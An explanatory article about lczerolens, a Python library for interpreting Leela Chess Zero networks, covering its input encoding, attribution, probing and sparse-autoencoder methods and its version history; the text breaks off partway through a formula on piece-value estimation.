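# lczerolens: Yoann Poupart's library for interpreting Leela Chess Zero networks

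## Leela's networks and the methods used to study them

lczerolens is an open-source Python library for examining the neural networks of Leela Chess Zero (lc0, or Leela for short), a free chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Yoann Poupart, a researcher who has worked at the ENS de Lyon and Sorbonne University, wrote the library and released its first version in February 2024. The documentation of lczerolens gives its goal as "to provide analysis tools for lc0 networks with torch", torch being PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for building and training neural networks.

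Leela plays far better than any human. Its networks learned their chess knowledge through training, rather than having people write it down, and store it as millions of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out how these numbers turn a position into a choice of move. lczerolens handles the chess-specific part of this work by encoding positions, loading networks and translating their outputs into moves.

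### The network and the search

Leela pairs a neural network with a tree search. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains how the two fit together. Starting from the position on the board, the search follows moves down a growing tree of positions, and at each step it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the network gave the move, $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined after it, $N$ is the number of visits to the move, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to the position before it. The constant $c$ sets how readily the search tries rarely visited moves. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. After many rounds, the engine plays the most visited move.

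lczerolens mainly concerns the network. A post on Poupart's blog, yp-edu's *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), gives a practical reason for leaving the search aside: interpreting both together can be harder, and the network is already a complex object by itself. It is also a strong player by itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the study that Poupart's post discusses, point to an online bot that used only a Leela network's move probabilities and reached ratings over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

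### From a position to 112 planes

The input to the network is a stack of 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one number per square. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) divides the stack into 104 planes of board history and 8 planes of game data. The history covers the current position and the seven before it, with 13 planes for each. Six of the 13 mark the pieces of the player to move, one plane per type in the order pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen, king, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Six more do the same for the opponent. The remaining plane is all ones if the position has occurred before in the game and all zeros otherwise.

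Each of the 8 planes of game data has one value across all 64 squares. The lczerolens source code numbers planes from 0, so these are planes 104 to 111. The first four record castling rights, queenside and then kingside, for the player to move and then for the opponent. Plane 108 contains only ones when Black is to move. Plane 109 holds the half-move clock, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. Plane 110 always contains zeros, and plane 111 always contains ones.

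The piece planes thus label pieces as "own" or "opponent's" rather than White or Black. When Black is to move, the code also flips the board, swapping rank 1 with rank 8, rank 2 with rank 7 and so on, so the player to move always advances in the same direction. Jenner and colleagues describe the board as rotated, but lczerolens mirrors it, which leaves the files in place; a rotation would move the e-file to the d-file. Anyone plotting results on a chessboard has to account for this difference, and the library's heatmap function has separate settings for flipped and rotated data.

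If a white knight is on f3 and White is to move, the knight goes in plane 1 because knights come second in the piece order. Counting from 0, the third rank is row 2 and the f-file is column 5, so the entry [1, 2, 5] is 1. If Black is to move instead, the knight is an opponent's piece and goes six planes later, in plane 7. The flip turns row 2 into row 5 and leaves the column unchanged, so the 1 is at [7, 5, 5]. With Black to move, plane 108 is also all ones. If the knight has just moved from g1, the planes for the previous position also show it there, at [20, 7, 6].

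With Black to move, a black knight on f6 is encoded at [1, 2, 5], the same entry as White's knight on f3 with White to move. The network therefore does not need to learn chess separately for each colour. However, it receives successive positions of a game in opposite orientations, which Poupart counts among the difficulties of comparing them.

Researchers often edit a position, say by removing a pawn, and an edited position has no earlier boards to give the network. lczerolens offers encodings that either copy the current board into all eight slots or leave the seven earlier ones at zero. Jenner and colleagues found that the history they supplied usually had little effect on the network's output, but in some positions it had a large effect, for reasons they could not identify. They fine-tuned their copy of the network to work without any history.

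### From the outputs to a move

The policy head, the part of the network that scores moves, returns 1,858 numbers. Each stands for a move from one square to another, and the total follows from the geometry of the board. Summed over all 64 starting squares, a queen on an empty board has 1,456 moves and a knight has 336, and between them these cover the moves of every other piece. A pawn can go from the seventh rank to the eighth in 22 ways. The ordinary entry for such a move means promotion to a knight, so promotion to a queen, rook or bishop needs 3 × 22 = 66 further entries, and 1,456 + 336 + 66 = 1,858. (The primer from Leela Chess Zero gives 1,862, but the example network in lczerolens' *Load Models* returns 1,858 scores.)

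Moves follow the same flip as the board. Black's knight move from g8 to f6 has the same index as White's from g1 to f3. The scores are raw numbers and include moves that are illegal in the position at hand, so the user keeps only the legal ones and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(m) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_{k \text{ legal}} e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_m$ is the score of move $m$.

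The WDL head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the player to move. The search uses a single number, and the simplest conversion subtracts the probability of a loss from that of a win, so a position with a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing has the value 0.3. Some networks also estimate how many moves remain in the game, but Maia-1100, the example in lczerolens' *Convert Official Weights*, does not. Maia-1100 is a small network in Leela's format, trained to predict the moves of human players at a modest rating.

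### Why Leela is a convenient test bed

The networks share this interface but differ greatly in architecture and size. The older ones are convolutional, meaning that each layer passes small 3×3 filters over the board, much as an image classifier does over a photograph. Leela Chess Zero lists typical sizes from 10 blocks of layers with 128 filters each to 24 blocks with 320. The newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the 64 squares take the place of words. Each square has its own activations in every layer, so a researcher can examine what the network has computed at a particular square, such as f3. Two published Leela transformers have about 109 million and 191 million parameters, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), while the smallest network that Jenner and colleagues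 used had 390,000.

Poupart argues for studying Leela because the project publishes networks of many architectures, depths and widths, along with many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The yp-edu post compares Leela to drosophila, the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories, and proposes a systematic comparison of the features that networks learn at different sizes and stages of training. Few other families of strong networks would allow this without training new ones. However, the Leela team trained its networks to win games and did not design them as a controlled series. Networks with different architectures may therefore differ in several respects at once, which makes them harder to compare cleanly than two checkpoints from the same training run.

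In a standard transformer, each attention head determines how much information to move between two squares by comparing the activations on those squares. Leela's transformers also add a bias for each pair of squares, and a separate module computes these biases from the whole board. Monroe and colleagues credit this module with much of the design's strength. Jenner and colleagues, who worked with an earlier network of the same type, expect the module to make it much harder to explain where an attention pattern comes from.

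### Methods for looking inside

Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For Leela that means up to 7,168 scores, one for each entry of the 112 planes, and adding up the scores on each square gives a heatmap of the board. The simplest such method is saliency, which uses the gradient:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

where $y$ is the output of interest, for instance the score of one move, and $x_i$ is an entry of the input. A large value means that a small change in the entry would change the output strongly. But chess has no small changes of this kind. A square has a knight on it or it does not, and the effect of a hundredth of a knight may be a poor guide to the effect of a whole one.

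Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, a paper on a later and more general interpretability library, groups it with the attribution methods that define their rules locally, layer by layer. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Biases aside, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the final heatmap divides up the actual score, whereas saliency measures only sensitivity. The division depends on the rule, and practitioners use several variants for different kinds of layer.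 The basic rule also assigns no relevance to an input of zero. An open file may be the only reason a rook move is good, but the zeros that mark its empty squares in the piece planes receive no relevance.

Probing tests what the network represents between its input and output, which heatmaps of the input reveal little about. The researcher collects activations for many positions, labels each position with a concept such as "the king is in check", and trains a small model, usually linear, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that a simple model can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also have learned the concept from the data by itself. Researchers usually guard against this with a control. Jenner and colleagues, for example, trained the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, where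 it reached 15% accuracy, compared with 92% on the trained network.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether information inside the network matters for its output. They run the network on a "clean" position and on a "corrupted" one that differs in some detail. They then repeat the clean run, but replace the activations of one component, such as one square in one layer, with those from the corrupted run. A common measure of the effect is the fall in the log odds of the best move, where a fall of 2 takes a move from a probability of 50% to about 12%. A large fall means that the component carried information the network needed. The reverse experiment puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether the component's information is enough to restore the answer. The choice of corrupted position matters because patching can only detect information that differs between the two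 positions, and if they differ in too many ways, the effect can't be attributed to a specific difference.

Even together, probing and patching do not establish what the network will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports chess puzzles in which a Leela network computes the right solution, in a form that probes can read and that affects the output, but its last layers then override it.

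Probing also requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for concepts without labels. In the simplest form, which Poupart sets out, an SAE turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector of features $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to minimise

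$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors. The right-hand term penalises active features, so that only a few dictionary entries are in use at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. SAEs are used because, as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) explains for chess networks, a network compresses many features into the same activations, and an SAE may separate them. A feature does not necessarily correspond to an idea a chess player would recognise. A person still has to look at the positions that activate it and decide what they have in common, and some features respond to one particular square or line of play.

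### Why the weight files need conversion

None of these methods can be applied directly to the files in which Leela's networks are normally distributed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Weights file format*, the files use Protocol Buffers, a Google format for structured data, and store the parameters as 16-bit numbers, with every multi-dimensional array flattened into a list. The page also says that nobody remembers for certain the order in which the arrays were flattened. Each file contains the parameters and a description of the network type, but the code that carries out the computation is in the lc0 engine, which its developers wrote in C++ for speed of play.

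PyTorch tools need a network's computation as a PyTorch module. Saliency relies on PyTorch to trace each operation and compute the gradient. Recording or patching activations usually relies on hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a chosen layer runs. The loading function in lczerolens therefore accepts only PyTorch files and files in ONNX, an exchange format for neural networks. An official Leela network must be converted to ONNX before any of the methods can be applied to it.

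## 2024: a library with its own interpretability methods

Versions 0.1 and 0.2 of lczerolens handled everything from loading a weight file to producing a heatmap, and included interpretability methods that Poupart removed in later versions. The citation file reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lczerolens* dates version 0.1.0 to 9 February 2024 and lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone reuse the code. The home page for version 0.2.0 advertised "pre-built Interpretability methods" as well as network loading.

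### From weight file to heatmap

In the README for version 0.2.0 of lczerolens, one function call converts an official weight file, `leela-network.pb.gz`, into `leela-network.onnx`. The call needs an optional extra that installs lc0's own code, which takes about ten minutes according to a notebook for a later version of lczerolens. Using lc0's code avoids the uncertainty about the order of the flattened arrays, because lc0 must read its own files correctly to play. The resulting ONNX file holds the weights and a graph of the operations that use them, such as convolutions, additions and matrix products.

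A separate package, onnx2torch, then builds a PyTorch module for each operation in the graph. Later lczerolens code imports the package's conversion function, and the name of an LRP option described below, `replace_onnx2torch`, indicates that early versions also relied on the package.

The result is a PyTorch network that accepts planes and returns numbers. The class `ModelWrapper` connects it to ordinary chess code. Its `predict` method accepts one board or several and returns the outputs by name, for instance `policy`. In the documentation for version 0.1.2 of lczerolens, `predict` also has options to track gradients and return the input planes, which let a user compute saliency directly. This was useful because the library had no lens for plain gradients, although the home page for 0.2.0 advertised "saliency maps".

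The README's example starts from the opening position. It decodes the index of the highest policy score into a move and plays it on the board. It does not first remove illegal moves, so it relies on the highest-scoring move being legal.

It then computes an LRP heatmap for the new position, in which Black is to move. The heatmap has one relevance score for each input entry, and the example selects plane 0, which encodes the pawns of the player to move, now Black. The code reverses the ranks to undo the flip in the input encoding and draws the plane's 64 scores on the board. Under the basic LRP rule, only squares with a black pawn can have a nonzero score in this picture. A user who wants to see how much the knights mattered has to choose another plane or add several together.

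The example fails as printed because it stores the relevance scores under one name and reads them under another. It also calls a method, `compute_heatmap`, that is missing from the library's class documentation. According to the README, full documentation was coming "soon".

### The lens classes

Each interpretability method had its own class, called a lens. The documentation lists three lenses for version 0.1.2 and six for version 0.2.0.

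| Lens | Earliest of the two versions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `PolicyLens` | 0.1.2 | computes the policy for a position |
| `LrpLens` | 0.1.2 | computes an LRP heatmap |
| `ProbingLens` | 0.1.2 | applies probes to activations |
| `ActivationLens` | 0.2.0 | stores the activations of chosen layers |
| `PatchingLens` | 0.2.0 | changes activations with functions that the user supplies |
| `CrpLens` | 0.2.0 | computes a heatmap by concept relevance propagation |

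Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is a variant of LRP that keeps the relevance of selected units at a chosen layer, sets the rest to zero and continues backwards from there. Suppose two units receive 6 and 2 of a total relevance of 8. If the user selects the first, CRP propagates only the 6 back to the input, and the heatmap shows which squares mattered through that unit. This helps when a single LRP heatmap mixes several reasons for a move.

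All six classes shared three methods. `is_compatible` checked whether the lens could work on a given network; the activation-caching lens accepted any PyTorch model. `analyse_board` applied the lens to one position. `analyse_dataset` applied it to many positions in batches and could save the results to disk, because the activations of a large set of positions soon exceed a computer's memory. A researcher could try a method on one board and then run it on thousands with little new code. The base class also let users register their own lenses under a name and create them by that name.

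The lenses shared an interface for calls but returned different types of results. One returned a heatmap and another a dictionary of activations, so the code that used the results still depended on which type it received.

The library also supplied labels for probing. Version 0.2.0 of lczerolens had classes for four concepts: whether a given piece is on the board, whether a piece is under threat, whether there is a threat of mate, and whether a player is ahead in material. Each class took a position and returned a whole number as the label, and a companion function scored a probe's predictions against these labels. The concepts about pieces and material could be relative to the player to move, which suits a network that receives its input in that form.

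Two further concepts concern the best legal move, and their labels come from the network itself. A probe trained on these labels measures how early in the layers the network's choice can be read, not whether that choice is a good move.

### Fitting LRP to a converted network

LRP was the hardest method to apply because it needs a rule for every operation in the network. Zennit is a PyTorch library for LRP and related methods. According to its *Getting started* guide, it replaces the gradients of PyTorch modules with relevance rules, so it works only on models built entirely from such modules, including activation functions.

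A network converted through ONNX may contain onnx2torch's own modules, and a rule written for a standard PyTorch layer will not apply to them. This can cause errors at additions, such as the residual connections in Leela's convolutional networks, which add a block's input to its output. If the two parts contribute 3 and 1 to a sum with relevance 8, LRP should send back 6 and 2. The ordinary gradient of a sum is 1 for each part, so without a special rule each receives the full 8 and the total doubles to 16. Over ten blocks the error can become very large. The option `replace_onnx2torch`, on by default in `LrpLens`, replaces the converted layers with ones that suit the relevance rules. Users could also supply their own assignment of rules to layers.

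The other option, `linearise_softmax`, is off by default. The basic LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to the terms of a weighted sum, and a softmax output is no such sum. One remedy is a linear approximation around the current scores:

$$p_i \approx \sum_j p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)\, z_j + b_i$$

Here $z_j$ are the scores, $p_i$ are the softmax outputs at those scores, $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and the constant $b_i$ makes the two sides equal at the current position. LXT, a library that extends LRP to transformers, lists a rule of this kind for the softmax in its *Drop-in replacements* documentation.

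The approximation can assign the net relevance to a constant that belongs to no square of the board. For example, with two scores of 2, each softmax output is 0.5. The first score contributes +0.5 to the first output and the second contributes −0.5, so they cancel and the constant supplies the full 0.5. Practitioners disagree on how to handle this, and according to LXT, two established versions of LRP for transformers treat the softmax differently.

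The option to linearise the softmax matters little for a convolutional Leela network, which uses softmax only at the end, where the WDL head turns three scores into probabilities. A transformer uses softmax in every attention layer, but linearising it there is not enough, because attention also multiplies activations together and that multiplication needs a rule too.

### Comparing a good continuation with a worse one

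In June 2024 Poupart published the paper on contrastive sparse autoencoders and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML that year. Most interpretability methods examine one position at a time, but Poupart's paper deals with plans, which unfold over several moves. It builds on work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who in 2023 looked for concepts in AlphaZero by contrasting the continuations the engine preferred with those it rejected.

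The method starts from a root position $s_0$ and follows two lines of play, one optimal by the network's own judgement and one suboptimal. For a position some moves into each line, it joins the activations to those of the root:

$$h^+ = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^+)], \qquad h^- = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^-)]$$

The plus sign marks the optimal line. Because the activations belong to single squares, a feature can later be drawn on the board. An SAE encodes each joined vector into features in two groups: shared features $c$, which should describe what the two lines have in common, and differentiating features $d$, which should describe what sets them apart. The contrastive loss pushes the groups into these roles:

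$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises a shared feature that takes different values in the two lines. The second term multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry (the symbol $\odot$), so it penalises a differentiating feature only when that feature is active in both lines. A feature with the values 3 and 0 adds a penalty of 3 if it is shared and none if it is differentiating. With the values 3 and 3, the penalty is zero for a shared feature and 9 for a differentiating one.

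An SAE could bring this loss to zero by switching all its features off, but the usual reconstruction loss prevents that. Poupart added two more terms. One requires the shared features to reconstruct the root position's activations, so that information about the root collects there. The other trains a linear probe on the differentiating features to predict whether a position came from the optimal line.

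The data came from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a championship for chess engines. Poupart dropped the opening moves and reports 20 million positions from the rest. That would be 1,000 positions per game, many times more than a normal chess game has, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. The continuations started from 200,000 randomly chosen positions for training and 20,000 for testing.

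### The formula for scoring moves

To generate continuations without running a full tree search, Poupart scored each move $a$ in position $s$ as

$$U(s,a) = \alpha V(s+a) + \beta M(s+a) + \gamma P(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the value of the position after the move, $M$ is a bonus based on the expected length of the game, and $P$ is the policy. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ came from a tournament in which four networks played with various settings against their own raw policy. Mostly they lost. On a scale where 0 means parity, value alone averaged −0.55, and the best setting, with equal weights on value and policy and none on length, averaged −0.05. The raw policy was thus the better guide for almost every network and setting.

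The class `ModelSampler` in later lczerolens source code uses the same formula, including the paper's definition of the length bonus, and calls the weights of the three terms `alpha`, `beta` and `gamma`. The bonus applies only when the value is above 0.8 or below -0.8, and at a weight of 1 it cannot exceed 0.0345. With a value of 0.9, a move that shortens the expected game by 10 moves gains about 0.018. Version 0.2.0 of lczerolens already had samplers with the same three weights and the same constants.

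The code seems to have a sign error. It evaluates the position after each move, when it is the opponent's turn, so the WDL head gives the opponent's chances. The code adds this value without negating it, so a positive $\alpha$ favours moves that leave the opponent better off. The length bonus makes sense only if $V$ is the value for the player who made the move, since it then rewards short games for the winning side. The same error in the tournament would help to explain why value did so badly, but the paper does not specify whose value it used.

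Poupart generated the suboptimal lines by sampling moves from the policy with the best move excluded. The library's `PolicySampler` has a matching option that lowers the top move's score to −1,000, so that move is almost never chosen.

The paper never mentions lczerolens, but the experiments probably used it for some steps. Poupart's workshop poster links to the lczerolens documentation under the label "Library", and that documentation lists the paper among its chess resources. The trained autoencoders in lczero-planning's *saes* are in a folder called `lc0-10-4238.onnx-policy`, which indicates a Leela network in ONNX form and probably continuations chosen by policy. This evidence does not establish which steps used lczerolens, or whether the experiments used any of its lenses.

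### What the autoencoder found

The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at once. Its reconstructions account for 81% of the variation in the activations (R² = 0.81), so the features don't capture whatever the network stores in the other 19%. The figures for training and validation data are almost identical.

To check whether the two groups of features had taken on their roles, Poupart trained linear probes on each group to tell optimal from suboptimal lines, and counted features that were almost never active or active very often:

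| Features | Active under 0.1% of the time | Active over 10% of the time | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 153 | 58 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating | 0 | 119 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| All | 153 | 177 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of positions labelled optimal that were optimal, with recall, the share of optimal positions that the probe found. By these scores, the differentiating features carry more information about which line is better. The paper's text states the opposite, that the probe did better on the shared features. The error is probably in the text, because the table fits the design, in which only the differentiating features were trained to separate the lines.

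Either way, the separation is weak. If half the positions come from each line, as the pairing implies, the precision and recall correspond to an accuracy of about 57% for the differentiating features and 54% for the shared ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that labelled every position optimal would get an F1 of 0.667, higher than any in the table. The scores may be low because the features don't capture much of what distinguishes a good plan, because a single square's activations contain little of it, or because the suboptimal lines are often nearly as good as the optimal ones.

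Poupart then collected the 16 samples that most activate each feature to see what it responds to. One feature seems to concern protection. On one board it is active on the king, on a traditionally safe square for the king and on the path between them. Another seems to mark threats by rooks. In one position a black rook should move to the highlighted square to give check, and in another a white rook should take a knight. Poupart describes both the features and the boards as cherry-picked, so the two examples show that such features can occur, but not how common they are among the 2,048 features.

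Other features are unwanted. One responds mostly to the square a1, whatever is on it. It also responds to a8, which is the same square from the network's side when Black is to move. Another is active on almost every square in one line of play and inactive on a board from elsewhere, so it works as a lookup table for that line. This problem is worse among the shared features, since their activity is concentrated on fewer lines. Poupart also grouped the features automatically by when they are active, to browse them without reading each one, but many did not fit a clear group.

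The appendix includes a preliminary comparison of four training checkpoints of a 10-layer network, using ordinary SAEs. The number of features active at once was higher in later layers and lower in stronger checkpoints. Poupart suggests that training compresses what the network stores, perhaps into sharper features. Four checkpoints of one network are too few to establish a trend, and Poupart warns that conclusions need care.

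The poster also reports an experiment on Lichess puzzles that, unlike these tests, shows whether the features affect the network's play. Poupart replaced the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, then removed one feature at a time. He measured how much each removal changed the perplexity, which is high when the network gives the right moves low probability, and how much it reduced reconstruction accuracy. Removing features from the contrastive autoencoder affected the moves more than removing them from an ordinary SAE did, and affected the reconstruction less. This is better evidence for the contrastive design than the probe scores, because it measures the network's output. However, the poster gives the result only as a plot of the two distributions, and it lists poor generalisation of the SAEs and a shallow analysis of the features' relevance among its limitations.

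## 2025 and 2026: the methods move to general frameworks

Poupart redesigned lczerolens twice after version 0.2, and each time he moved more of the interpretability work to other libraries. Version 0.3 ran its lenses on nnsight, a general PyTorch library for reading and changing activations. Version 0.4 has no lenses, and users apply whichever PyTorch interpretability framework they prefer. In the summer of 2026 the library's focus shifted again, towards analysing moves and searches.

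### Version 0.3: a generic lens on nnsight

In version 0.3 the class that wraps a network, `LczeroModel`, became a subclass of nnsight's main class and inherited its `trace` method. lczerolens describes this method as giving access to "the future inputs and outputs of modules". Inside a `trace` block, the user states which activations to save or change. These activations are placeholders until the block ends, when nnsight runs the network, makes the changes and fills in the saved values. Several positions can share one batch with separate instructions for each, which suits activation patching because the clean and corrupted positions need different treatment.

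The new `Lens` class builds on this. A lens for a particular method has to supply only one function, `_intervene`, which acts on the network during the traced run. The base class's `analyse` method checks that the network is an `LczeroModel`, prepares it, opens the trace, calls `_intervene` and returns a dictionary. The original lenses had returned different types of results, so returning a dictionary made the code that used them more uniform. For large datasets, `analyse_batched` returns the results one batch at a time. Unlike `analyse_dataset` in version 0.2, it has no option to write them to disk, so the user has to store them.

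A lens selects layers whose names match a pattern, written as a regular expression. According to the lczerolens source code, the pattern must match from the start of the name but need not cover all of it. In a network with 19 blocks, `block1` therefore selects blocks 1 and 10 to 18, while `block1/` selects only block 1. The default pattern matches nothing, and the base class raises no error when no layers match, so a spelling mistake can go unnoticed.

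Version 0.3 still came with ready-made lenses. One stored activations, and another computed gradients, which version 0.2 had no lens for. A `CompositeLens` combined several lenses in one analysis. The documentation's example of it passes the board first and the network by name, but `analyse` in the base class expects the network first, so the example would probably fail.

Users could now write new interventions concisely, but they had to learn nnsight's placeholders, which behave differently from ordinary PyTorch values inside a trace. Tools such as Zennit, which works on PyTorch modules, also became harder to apply because in version 0.3 the module sat inside nnsight's wrapper.

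### Version 0.4: the methods leave the library

lczerolens' *Index* for version 0.4 has no entry for a lens. In the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Poupart calls the library "framework-agnostic" and suggests using it with tdhook, captum, zennit or nnsight. Captum is a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, and tdhook is Poupart's own general interpretability library.

`LczeroModel` is now a `TensorDictModule`, a PyTorch module that reads its inputs from a dictionary of arrays and adds its outputs to the same dictionary. Tools that expect a PyTorch module can use it directly. In lczerolens' *Walkthrough*, Poupart gives the Maia-1100 network a position with Black to move. The resulting dictionary contains the 112 input planes (`board`), 1,858 move scores (`policy`), and the chances of a win, draw and loss (`wdl`), which are 2.7%, 5.9% and 91.4%. The move with the highest policy score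 is illegal, which Poupart attributes to training on legal moves only.

For tools that require a network with a single output, lczerolens provides "flows", versions of the network that return only the policy, the value, the WDL probabilities or the expected game length. This version of the library also made networks easier to obtain. `from_hf` downloads a network from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and `push_to_hf` uploads one. The project hosts converted networks there, including Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, so users don't have to convert these from Leela's own format. The files contain whole PyTorch modules as well as weights, and the loading function lets them run code by default, so loading a file from an untrusted source is risky.

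Everything specific to chess stayed:

- boards, with their encodings, move indices and heatmaps;
- the concepts that supply labels for probing, including ones that join two concepts with "and" or "or";
- classes for games, positions and Lichess puzzles;
- the samplers that generate continuations;
- a tree search that can use a network, a count of material or random numbers to evaluate positions;
- the conversion functions and an interface to lc0's own code.

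lczerolens also became lighter to install. Its main requirements are PyTorch, onnx2torch, tensordict and python-chess. Plotting, lc0's code and Hugging Face access are optional extras.

The change makes the library harder to use for people who want a ready-made analysis. Code written for the old lenses no longer runs, and newcomers have to learn a second library before they can produce a heatmap. The user or the other library must now handle difficulties such as fitting LRP rules to converted layers, which `LrpLens` had tried to handle. Documentation that could have helped was slow to appear. The README's example under "Framework-Agnostic Interpretability" loads a network and a board, then ends with the comment "TODO: complete this example". The Getting Started page had a notice that the tutorials section was still under construction.

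### tdhook

The tdhook paper helps to explain why Poupart moved the methods out. He compares seven interpretability libraries and counts no ready-made methods in nnsight, more than 35 in captum and more than 25 in tdhook. A library built on nnsight needs its own code for each method, as lczerolens 0.3 did. Captum has the methods but no general way to change activations, and Zennit covers only LRP and related methods. Poupart says he chose the compared features to highlight tdhook's strengths, but the other libraries' gaps were real for chess networks, where a researcher may want attribution, probing and patching on a network with several outputs.

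Tdhook depends only on PyTorch and tensordict. The user creates an object for the chosen method and calls its `prepare` function on the network. The network runs with the necessary hooks inside a `with` block, and tdhook restores the network when the block ends. The attributions are stored in the output dictionary under `attr`. The methods include six LRP rules and the conditional variant that the old `CrpLens` used, so a user of version 0.4 can in principle repeat most of what the original lenses did.

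### Extracting attention maps

A notebook that Poupart ran in September 2025, lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps*, shows the new division of labour. It downloads the transformer from the look-ahead study by Jenner and colleagues, and lczerolens turns a position into input planes. Tdhook's `ActivationCaching` then stores the output of every layer whose name matches this pattern:

`encoder\d+/mha/QK/softmax`

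Here `\d+` stands for any number, and the rest of the name identifies the step where an attention head has converted its scores into weights. This gives 15 arrays, one per layer, each with the shape 1 × 24 × 64 × 64, for one position, 24 heads, and a weight for every pair of squares. A single position therefore produces 360 attention maps containing nearly 1.5 million numbers. At four bytes per number, 512 positions would fill about 3 gigabytes, so it is better to select only the layers and heads of interest.

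The notebook selects head 5 of layer 9 and takes the row for f3, where White has a knight. The row's 64 weights add up to 1, and each weight is one square's share of what the head passes to f3. The lczerolens heatmap function draws these weights on the board. With Black to move, the same row would belong to f6 because the encoding flips the board.

`ActivationLens` could already store activations in version 0.2, so the move to tdhook required only a few lines of code and a layer name here. The notebook does not interpret the map. A large weight means that the head gives that square a large share of its attention, but not that the information affected the move. Establishing an effect on the move would take a patching experiment.

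The notebook then plots gradients for Maia-1900 on the same position. One heatmap averages them over all 12 piece planes. A square's gradients for the player's own knight and an opponent's knight often have opposite signs and can cancel, so a pale square on this map may still matter a lot.

Another heatmap uses Grad-CAM, which combines a convolutional layer's activations with their gradients, to explain the policy score of the network's preferred move. That move scores 10.60, and the runner-up scores 10.55. A heatmap for the first score alone cannot show why the network prefers that move, because mostly the same squares may support both moves. The difference between the two scores would be a better target.

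### Saliency on a mate in two

The tdhook paper includes an experiment with Maia-1900, a six-block convolutional network that resembles Maia-1100 but imitates stronger players. Poupart used a Lichess puzzle in which Black mates in two. The rook goes from e3 to e1 with check, the white king moves from b1 to a2, and the rook mates on a1, where the bishop protects it. Poupart computed saliency for two outputs, the score of the best legal move and the probability of a win.

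For the move, the rook and the bishop have positive saliency and the white king has negative saliency. Poupart reads this as reflecting the mating sequence. The bishop matters only at the end of that sequence, since without it the king could take the rook on a1. For the win probability, the attacking pieces are strongly positive, while Black's own king and a pawn are negative, which Poupart explains as weak points. White's queen is also strongly positive, which Poupart interprets as marking it as a target because Black's knight can capture it.

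These explanations fit the position, but Poupart found them after seeing the heatmaps. If the white queen had come out negative, "a dangerous enemy piece" would have explained it just as well. A firmer test would be to remove the bishop and check whether the score of the rook move falls. Poupart concludes that "the predictive power of the saliency is limited", though he thinks it can give basic insights about the network.

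### Estimating what the pieces are worth

lczerolens' *Piece Value Estimation Using LRP* applies the same method to many positions and compares the result with something chess players already know. Textbooks usually value a knight or a bishop at 3 pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Nobody gave these numbers to Leela's networks. If training has led a network to something similar, its estimate of the result should depend more on a queen than on a pawn.

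The title mentions LRP, but the code uses tdhook's `Saliency` class and applies no LRP rule. The results therefore measure how sensitive the network's estimate is to each piece, not each piece's share of that estimate. The title may be left over from an earlier notebook that did use LRP, since lczerolens' *Tutorials* already listed it for version 0.3.1.

The notebook uses 512 positions and two networks, `256x19-4508` and `256x19-1876`, which it calls the strong and the weak model. The names suggest that both have 19 blocks with 256 filters each, so size should not explain a difference between them. The target is the probability of a win minus that of a loss, $W - L$. For each position $b$ and each type of piece $t$, the code averages the gradient over the squares $O_t(b)$ where the player to move has such a piece:

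$$r_t(b) = \frac{1}{|O_t(b)|} \sum_{s \in O_t(b)} \frac{\partial (W - L)}{\partial x_{t,s}}$$

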